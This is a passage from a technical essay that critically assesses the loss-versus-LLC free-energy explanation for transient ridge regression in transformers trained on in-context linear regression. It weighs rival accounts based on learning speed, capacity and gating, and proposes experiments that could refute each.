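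So $n$ cannot be the number of sequences seen. If it were, the posterior would put more weight on dMMSE than on ridge before the network had learned to do regression, and there would be no transient ridge.

Carroll and colleagues never claimed that $n$ equals the amount of training. Their predictions about the order of the solutions and the later turn at larger $M$ can hold as long as $n$ increases during training. But until someone specifies how $n$ depends on training, the theory can't predict when a network should turn, so no observed critical time can contradict it.

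### What an effective sample size would have to do

A network trained by gradient descent probably learns less from each sequence than an ideal Bayesian would, so one could replace $n$ with a smaller effective sample size. For the network with 64 tasks, a loss gap of 0.0078 and an LLC gap of 20 would require each effective sample to represent about 360 real sequences. With the more realistic loss gap of 0.625 and an LLC gap of 200, each would have to represent about 3,800.

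The conversion should also be the same for every $M$, since the networks share an architecture, a batch size and a learning-rate schedule. A constant discount would fail this test because it would lengthen all the predicted times by the same factor, leaving their ratios wrong.

The ratios are a problem because the loss gap shrinks slowly. Each extra example rules out roughly nine tenths of the remaining tasks, so going from 32 to 128 tasks adds less than one example to the number dMMSE needs to identify the task. By a rough calculation, the average loss gap falls by only about a fifth over that range. The estimated LLC of dMMSE stays flat, yet the critical time grows 4.6-fold. For the theory to fit these results, the effective sample size would have to grow roughly as the sixth root of the number of steps. Alternatively, the true LLC gap may keep growing without this showing up in the estimates.

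*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* develops an effective sample size for a related theory. It assumes that a network's loss approaches its final value as a power law, with the remaining excess proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$ after $N$ updates. Adding up this excess over training and dividing by what an ideal Bayesian learner would gain from one update gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

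Here $\gamma$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the sampler's localisation strength. The log-odds for memorising are then $N_{\text{eff}}$ times the loss gap, minus a complexity penalty. Setting them to zero gives the predicted time of the switch:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\text{complexity gap}}{\gamma \times \text{loss gap}}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The exponent magnifies differences between values of $M$, so a modest change in the gaps can produce a large delay. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio in the brackets quadruples the time.

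The theory has three free parameters, fitted to part of a grid of training times and task diversities. In linear regression it reproduced the networks' predictions with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97, so a tradeoff between loss and complexity can match the timing once the sample size is adjusted. However, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are estimated from the runs themselves, so the theory does not derive the timescale independently. It also measures complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data to estimate the length of its shortest program, whereas the free-energy formula uses the LLC multiplied by $\log n$. The good fit therefore supports this general kind of tradeoff but does not show that the LLC is the right measure of complexity.

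### The learning rate was still rising

Every network that turned towards dMMSE did so during the 50,000-step learning-rate warm-up, at a learning rate of about 0.00015 for the network with 16 tasks and about 0.00088 for the one with 128. A higher learning rate increases the random movement caused by training on small batches. The networks that turned later had therefore seen more data and were also training with more noise.

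A common approximation for plain gradient descent treats this noise as a temperature proportional to the learning rate. In the free-energy formula, a higher temperature means a smaller $\beta$, and the balance between solutions depends on $n\beta$. During a linear warm-up, the amount of data and the temperature both grow in proportion to the number of steps, so $n\beta$ would stay constant and the preference would not change until the warm-up ended at step 50,000. But the networks with 16 to 128 tasks all turned before step 15,000. Adam rescales its steps, so the approximation may not apply, but it shows that the learning-rate schedule can matter as much as the amount of data.

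Transience itself doesn't depend on a long warm-up. The regression networks in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* were trained for 100,000 steps, with a warm-up of only 5,000 and a constant learning rate afterwards. Those trained on 64 tasks still moved toward ridge regression and then away from it. The confound affects the comparison of critical times across $M$.

### Ridge stays when it should leave

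The formula has no task diversity threshold, only a switch that comes later and later as $M$ grows.

The trend in the critical times suggests that some networks that stayed at ridge had enough time to leave. From 64 to 256 tasks, the critical time grows roughly as $M^{0.85}$. If this continued, a network with 362 tasks would turn at about step 40,000 and one with 1,024 tasks at about step 96,000. The turn would fall beyond the end of training only for networks with about 2,000 tasks or more.

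But a network can start to move away from ridge regression and then continue very slowly. The network with 256 tasks reached its lowest loss on new tasks at step 29,700, and 120,000 steps later it had gone only part of the way to dMMSE. The threshold may be the point where this movement becomes too slow to see.

Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations and reach no firm conclusion.

### Could the network be too small?

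dMMSE can be preferable to ridge only if the network can implement it well enough to achieve a lower loss. Any given network will fail to do this when $M$ is large enough, and ridge will then be the best solution available to it.

There is some evidence that the threshold depends on model size. Carroll and colleagues' smaller architectures have slightly lower thresholds. Raventós and colleagues also found a lower threshold in their small model (between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks) than in their main one. Making the small model wider or deeper raised its threshold, but making the main model wider had no effect.

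However, a simple shortage of storage is unlikely. A list of 362 tasks contains 2,896 numbers, and Carroll and colleagues' network has 2.65 million parameters. Raventós and colleagues' small model has only about 200,000 parameters, by the usual count for its design, yet its threshold is several times higher. It has four layers, while Carroll and colleagues' network has two, so depth may matter more than the number of parameters, although the two studies also differ in noise and training schedule.

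Another experiment by Raventós and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a storage limit. They used one larger architecture on tasks of different dimensions and found thresholds of roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks at $D = 8$, 16 and 32. If storage set the limit, the threshold should have fallen as each task took up more room. Instead it rose, and the list of tasks at the threshold contains 16 times as many numbers at $D = 32$ as at $D = 8$.

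They also tested whether their networks were imprecise memorisers. They blurred dMMSE by replacing each stored task with a small Gaussian cloud, using the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The trained networks still did better on new tasks than this blurred predictor, so they were doing something closer to ridge regression.

Capacity could still have a more gradual effect. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, networks with wider feed-forward layers memorised more, and the fitted complexity penalty fell as width increased. Complex solutions may carry a smaller penalty in a larger network even when a smaller one could still represent them. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) also finds a transition from memorising to generalising in a simplified transformer, and calculates the number of tasks per dimension at which it happens.

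### Did training stop too soon?

If the switch comes later with every added task, networks above the threshold may still switch if trained for longer. The best support comes from the urn experiments in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, where a small transformer is shown balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next one. Each urn has its own mix of colours, so the number of urns in training corresponds to $M$.

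The researchers trained networks on up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps. To look for transience at higher diversity, they trained a network on 256 urns for 2 million steps and another on 512 urns for 10 million. They gradually lowered the learning rate, which brought the networks closer to the theory's predicted path. Both networks eventually switched from generalising to memorising, even later than the theory predicted. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, such networks could easily appear to generalise permanently.

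Even at high diversity, the urn networks drifted slowly towards memorising. This conflicts with the finding of Raventós and colleagues that more training above the threshold moves a network closer to ridge. To check whether their networks were under-trained, they extended runs of their small model from 500,000 to 2 million steps, and the threshold did not move. Below the threshold, the step at which the network was closest to ridge followed a regular trend up to $2^{10}$ tasks. With more tasks than that, the distance to ridge was still falling at 2 million steps, past the point where the trend predicted it would reach its minimum.

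Raventós and colleagues took this sudden break as evidence of different learning dynamics above the threshold. They also noted that their learning rate decayed during training. It reached zero at the end, so the last part of a long run could change the network only slightly. Their experiment is evidence against under-training in regression but does not rule it out.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the critical times around the threshold are far from the end of training in their own networks. This is a good objection to the idea that the networks had no time to begin turning, but it doesn't show that they had time to finish.

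### Did the networks lose the ability to change?

Networks may follow something like the Bayesian tradeoff only early in training, and afterwards change much more slowly or resist change altogether. Carroll and colleagues call this a loss of neuroplasticity, by analogy with the brain.

Their evidence is only that, as $M$ approaches the threshold, the critical time moves into the period when the LLC estimates of all the runs start to fall. In a similar network that Hoogland and colleagues studied, many weights collapsed to zero during such a fall, which could make it harder to build a new solution.

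The critical times also fit this idea. None falls between 39,900 and 138,000 steps, and the later ones belong to networks that were still improving on new tasks near the end, so no network began a clear move towards dMMSE after the first third of training. But the warm-up ended at step 50,000, so a change in the optimiser could explain the same pattern. Nobody has measured the weight collapse directly in these networks.

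The urn networks show that a transformer can switch solutions after a very large number of steps, so the switch isn't always limited to an early window. But those networks had a different task and a falling learning rate, and they may not have gone through a similar collapse. The networks with 182 and 256 regression tasks were also still improving slowly when training stopped, which looks more like slower learning than a complete loss of plasticity.

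### Is training simply not Bayesian?

Raventós and colleagues described the threshold as non-Bayesian in-context learning, because the network's predictions depart from the best Bayesian predictor for its training tasks. Carroll and colleagues describe it as non-Bayesian pre-training, because the posterior over parameters would eventually move to dMMSE but gradient descent doesn't follow it.

This could happen if the two solutions lie in separate basins. Raventós and colleagues checked the training loss along straight lines between the final parameters of different networks. They found no significant barrier between networks trained on many tasks and one trained on unlimited tasks, but large barriers between the unlimited-task network and those trained on fewer than $2^{13}$ tasks. Gradient descent, unlike the posterior, has to go around such a barrier. However, a straight line is only one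 possible route, and networks at intermediate $M$ do move from ridge-like behaviour to dMMSE.

Training may also favour simple solutions in a way that doesn't weaken as data accumulate. In Bayesian inference, a fixed prior against large weights matters less as $n$ grows, but weight decay acts at every training step, so it can make ridge the better solution permanently if dMMSE needs larger weights. Raventós and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowered the threshold. Carroll and colleagues used no weight decay, so any similar lasting bias would have to come from the optimiser itself. Raventós and colleagues suggest that such implicit regularisation may exist, but they don't identify it.

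Training is not exactly Bayesian, but this explains little until someone describes the rule that training does follow. The more specific evidence suggests that departures from ridge regression become very slow, and that network size affects where the threshold lies. An effective sample size that almost stops growing would describe this behaviour and could also explain the late critical times. But its growth would have to be specified before the runs, because a curve chosen afterwards could fit almost any timing.

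## What results would refute the account or favour a rival?

Carroll and colleagues' account of transient ridge has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form depends only on which solution has the lower loss and which has the lower LLC. A network approaches ridge first because ridge has the lower LLC, and it ends at dMMSE because dMMSE has the lower loss. In the strong form, the sizes of the differences in loss and LLC also determine when the network leaves ridge.

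A run in which ridge fades even though dMMSE's LLC is no higher than ridge's would refute the weak form of the account. With lower loss and no extra complexity, dMMSE should lead from the start. A network that goes straight to dMMSE is less informative, because a large loss gap can make the switch happen so early that ridge never shows in the outputs, even if dMMSE has the higher LLC.

The strong form also requires that, if two task lists give the same loss gap but different LLC gaps, the network with the larger LLC gap leaves ridge later. One can test this without knowing how training steps convert into the sample size $n$, as long as $n$ only increases during training and both networks share the same conversion. Testing the order of departure is more useful than testing the exact switching times, because counting each training sequence as one sample already predicts times that are far too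 early.

### Results that would count against it

| Possible result | What it would count against | What Carroll and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge fades although dMMSE has an equal or lower LLC | both forms | compared final checkpoints and found a higher LLC for dMMSE at intermediate $M$ |
| The order of the two LLCs reverses under equally well-calibrated sampler settings | the evidence for both forms | tuned the sampler on a few runs, then made the comparison at one setting |
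| Ridge-like parameters are a saddle of the loss on $M$ tasks | the derivation of both forms | assumed a local minimum |
| A larger LLC gap at the same loss gap leaves the switching time unchanged | the strong form | varied $M$, which can change both gaps |

The account could survive a finding that dMMSE has a lower LLC than ridge, because the lower-order terms of the free-energy formula could offset the difference. Suppose dMMSE has an LLC 10 lower than ridge's and a loss 0.01 lower. If the lower-order terms favour ridge by 100, ridge still has the lower free energy until about $n = 2{,}270$. Differences in curvature alone could produce a difference of 100. A defender could also argue that the LLC was measured at different ridge parameters from the ones that shaped training.

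One could measure the lower-order terms instead of assuming that they cancel. Let $F(s)$ be the local free energy when the sampler gives the loss a weight of $s$. Then

$$F(n) - F(0) = \int_0^n \langle L \rangle_s \, ds,$$

where $\langle L \rangle_s$ is the average sampled loss at that weight. With the same localisation strength around both solutions, $F(0)$ is the same for both. The difference between their integrals therefore includes the loss term, the LLC term and everything the usual formula leaves out. This would take many sampler runs per solution, and the answer would still describe a posterior rather than Adam.

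If the order of the LLCs depends on the sampler settings, the account could still be true, but it would lose its main evidence. One setting could be convincingly defended as the right one only for a reason that has nothing to do with ridge and dMMSE, such as better performance on networks with known LLCs.

If ridge is a saddle, it has no LLC, and the formula for comparing two minima doesn't apply. The weak form might still hold in a modified version, because a region has a posterior probability whether or not it contains a minimum. The region around ridge could hold most of the posterior at small $n$ even if the loss slopes down out of it. But the account would then be about the free energy of a region, and the LLC estimate for ridge would no longer be evidence for the account.

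A switching time that does not vary with the LLC gap would be the hardest result to reconcile with the account. Lower-order terms could offset the effect of a larger gap in one pair of runs, but to produce the same result across many pairs, they would have to offset it almost exactly each time.

Each of these replies is reasonable by itself, but together they would make the account untestable. Free constants, a free choice of governing parameters, an adjustable clock and sampler settings chosen after seeing the results could fit any LLC curve and any switching time. An extra assumption is harmless if someone can check it without using the result it is supposed to explain.

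### Rival explanations

One rival account explains the order by learning speed. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, trained a one-layer transformer to label an item when the context contains a copy of that item with its label. The network can copy the label from the context or memorise the labels of all $K$ training items. In their simplified model, an attention head copies, a separate feed-forward part memorises, and the network adds their outputs. Each part learns only from the errors the other leaves, so whichever learns faster slows the other down. With many items, the network learns to copy before it has finished memorising. The theory predicts that the threshold in $K$ for this grows with context length to the power 1.43, and they measured an exponent of 1.41 in the original transformer.

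To explain why copying later fades, Nguyen and Reddy add a penalty on large weights in the attention head. The strength $w$ of the copying output then approximately satisfies $we^w = c/\lambda_w$, where $\lambda_w$ is the size of the penalty and $c$ shrinks as the network memorises. With $\lambda_w = 0.001$, $w$ falls from 5.2 at $c = 1$ to about 0.6 at $c = 0.001$. Without the penalty, copying never fades in this model.

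Carroll and colleagues used no weight decay and ridge still faded, so a mechanism that depends on weight decay can't explain the fading in their networks. Learning speed could still explain why ridge comes first. The loss alone may be enough to remove ridge in regression. Ridge and dMMSE give different predictions, so once the network has memorised the tasks, mixing some ridge into a good dMMSE prediction adds error. In the labelling task, copying and memorising give the same correct answer, so dropping copying wouldn't lower the loss.

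The best evidence that learning speed matters comes from Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed list of Markov chains. Above about 94 chains, the network learns to estimate a new chain's transition probabilities from the context. Below that number, it memorises the chains without learning this general method. They then rescaled some of the gradients in the general method's circuit so that it learned more slowly, without changing what the network computes at any parameter setting. This roughly doubled the threshold.

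This result is a serious problem for any account based only on the loss landscape. The change didn't alter the landscape, so every solution kept its loss, its LLC and its lower-order terms. Slower training can't explain the result either, because it would delay the switches without changing which solutions appear. In regression, the corresponding boundary is the value of $M$ where transient ridge begins. The two LLCs cross near that value, which is Carroll and colleagues' most informative result.

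The experiment doesn't show that complexity is irrelevant, because it used a different task and changed whether the general method appears rather than when it fades. A factor of two also leaves plenty of room for other causes. In another experiment, Gibson and colleagues fed the identity of the correct chain into the network's second feed-forward block, and the boundary moved up tenfold. Both explanations fit that result, because the extra information makes memorisation faster and presumably simpler.

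Gibson and colleagues think transience ends at high diversity for a different reason. They suggest that the network can't reliably store more than about 7,000 chains. The delay between the network learning the general method and doing better by memorising grows roughly as $(7{,}000 - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains. By this fit, the delay is 36 times as long at 6,000 chains as at 1,000. So learning speed and capacity may both matter, at different ends of the transient range.

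Another rival account explains the order of the solutions by their relative accuracy. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) proposes that a network separately learns an in-context predictor, a memorising predictor and a gate that chooses between them for each input. The gate selects the in-context predictor where training data are scarce, and shifts to memorisation as the network sees more examples. Applied to regression, this would mean that ridge comes first because it is more accurate than a half-learned dMMSE, although less accurate than a fully learned one. This would be a simple explanation of why dMMSE's advantage doesn't show from the start. But the account also needs to explain why dMMSE takes longer to learn. An obvious candidate is the number of vectors to store, so complexity may still matter through its effect on learning speed.

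The two solutions may cooperate as well as compete. In Gibson and colleagues' networks, the general method and the later memorising method both use a first layer that attends to the previous state, so learning one could help the other to form. But they use the second attention layer in different ways, so they could compete for it later. If ridge and dMMSE share parts like this, treating them as separate solutions with fixed LLCs may miss much of their interaction.

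*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) is closer to this account than the other rivals are, since it keeps the tradeoff but measures complexity by compressed length instead of the LLC. An ideal predictor's compressed length doesn't depend on the architecture, but the LLC does. Comparing architectures could therefore distinguish between the two measures, provided that researchers don't refit the complexity penalty for each architecture.

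### Why a rising LLC fits several of them

| Explanation | What the LLC can do at the switch |
|---|---|
| Tradeoff between loss and the LLC | has to rise, unless lower-order terms intervene |
| Different learning speeds | probably rises, but need not |
| Changing relative accuracy | probably rises, perhaps gradually as the network memorises one task after another |
| Cooperation and competition | can rise, stay level or fall, depending on the shared parts |
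| Tradeoff between loss and compressed length | probably rises, but need not |

In all of these explanations, the network ends up storing individual tasks, which makes the loss sensitive to more parameters. In Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model, the copying head has two parameters, which can add at most 1 to the LLC, while the memorising part has hundreds of thousands. The LLC would almost certainly rise as memorisation replaced copying, even though their explanation doesn't use the LLC.

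The shape of the rise may not help much either, because slow memorisation could raise the LLC suddenly, as a switch between solutions might. While copying works, errors in the stored labels add little to the loss. At a copying strength of 5.2, they add only about half a percent of what they would add without copying. The estimate could therefore stay low while the network memorises, then jump when copying fades. Even a clear spike at the critical time would be compatible with an explanation based on learning speed.

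### Changing the LLC through the training data

Wang and Murfet's *Patterning* (January 2026) comes closer to a causal test by choosing training data for its estimated effect on the LLCs of two competing solutions. The transformers classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as correctly nested or not. A network can check the nesting itself or only check that there are as many opening as closing parentheses. The training data omit every string on which these two rules disagree, so either rule can reach perfect accuracy on them. Accuracy on the omitted strings shows which rule a network has learned.

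Since the two rules have equal loss, the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each of 1,024 training strings would change the LLC around networks that had learned one or the other rule. They used the strings whose effects differed most between the rules to design two new datasets. They then trained 100 networks on each new dataset and 100 on the original data.

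| Training data | Effect on the LLCs of existing networks | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| More strings that are nested except for two extra closing parentheses | rises for nesting, hardly changes for counting | 0.004 |
| More strings whose counts are nearly equal | falls for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

The first intervention made the nesting rule more complex, as planned, and all 100 networks learned to count instead. Wang and Murfet meant the second intervention to make counting more complex, but it made nesting simpler. The networks still shifted towards nesting, as expected from the new gap between the LLCs. Both outcomes fit the theory, although the method for controlling the LLC worked as intended only the first time.

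This shows that the choice of data caused the networks to learn different rules, but not that the LLC was the reason, because new training strings also change the gradients and so how fast each rule is learned. By contrast, Gibson and colleagues' experiment changed learning speed without changing the landscape.

The results on the original data also suggest that the LLC has a weaker influence than the formula implies. With 200,000 training strings and equal lower-order terms, a difference of 1 in the LLC should make the simpler rule 200,000 times as probable. But some networks learned to count and others to check nesting. Either the two LLCs were almost equal, or the lower-order terms matter, or training follows the posterior only loosely.

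For transient ridge, the main limitation is that Wang and Murfet tested the final choice between solutions with equal loss, so there was no tradeoff against loss and no switch during training to explain. They did change the timing of a transition in a small language model, by giving more weight to repeated phrases so that the induction circuit formed earlier. But the extra weight also increases how much the circuit lowers the training loss, so we can learn little about the LLC from this result.

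### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Restarting training from ridge would answer several questions. One could take the network trained on unlimited tasks and continue training it on lists of 16, 64, 128 and 362 tasks at a constant learning rate. Before each restart, one would estimate the LLC of these ridge parameters and of a dMMSE network using the loss on the same list, except at 362 tasks, where there is no dMMSE network to measure and only the restart is possible. The gradient and the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian would show whether ridge is near a minimum of that loss, near a saddle or on a slope.

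Restarting training from two checkpoints would help, one from soon after the network learns ridge and one from after the late fall in its LLC. If the network takes much longer to leave ridge from the later checkpoint on the same list, it has probably become harder to change. A delay that grows with $M$ would be weaker evidence, because the tradeoff account and the learning-speed account both predict it.

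A direct test of the strong form would change the LLC gap while keeping the loss gap fixed. One way would be to make some task lists easier to store. For example, adding each of 8 vectors to each of 8 others gives 64 tasks, which the network could store as 128 numbers instead of 512. The loss gap can be calculated from the two ideal predictors precisely enough to choose structured and random lists with matching gaps. If the structured lists lower the LLC of dMMSE, networks trained on them should leave ridge earlier.

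That result still wouldn't rule out learning speed as an explanation, since a list that is easier to store is probably quicker to learn. The complementary test is to change the learning speed without changing the loss landscape, as Gibson and colleagues did. Carroll and colleagues did not trace the circuits in their networks, so the simplest version would use different learning rates for different layers. If this changes the value of $M$ at which transient ridge begins, loss and the LLC can't be the whole explanation in regression either.

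Changing the initial parameters also leaves the landscape unchanged, so extra seeds can test the account as well as check for noise. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, the time needed to learn copying grows exponentially as one initial parameter is lowered, by a factor of about 2.7 for each decrease of 1. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 seeds near the boundary of 94 chains, and each network either learned the general method early or did not learn it within 50,000 steps. If regression networks with 6 to 16 tasks split in the same way, both the onset of transience in a single seed and its agreement with the LLC crossing are partly luck.

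Carroll and colleagues propose preventing the late collapse of weights. One could try fixing the layer-normalisation weights at 1, although other weights might still collapse. This changes the architecture, so it requires new estimates for both solutions. Runs with 64 to 128 tasks would be the most useful, because the collapse may be hiding a rise there.

Lee and colleagues make a prediction, without using the LLC estimate, about how giving more weight to one training example changes the loss on another. When the posterior is split between two solutions, with probabilities $\pi$ and $1-\pi$, part of this influence is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the difference between the solutions' losses on the first example, times the same difference on the second. This part is largest when $\pi = 0.5$. If the two solutions are ridge and dMMSE, extra weight on one training task should therefore help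 with other training tasks and hurt performance on new ones most strongly around the switch between the solutions.

In a small linear network, Lee and colleagues found that removing an example for a short period did the most damage when its estimated influence peaked. One could likewise briefly remove a few regression tasks before, during and after the critical time. But a peak in damage during the critical time would not be decisive, because a gate switching between predictors could also be most sensitive to data halfway through the switch.

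For any of these tests, researchers should fix the predictions before looking at the new runs, along with the sampler settings, the criterion for leaving ridge, and the size of the rise in the LLC that the account requires. They could fit the conversion from training steps to $n$ on networks with 16 to 46 tasks, then use it unchanged to predict when networks with 64 to 128 tasks leave. The strong form would be wrong if, among networks with matched loss gaps, those with larger LLC gaps left no later. The weak form would be wrong if dMMSE had the lower full free energy throughout a run that still passed near ridge.
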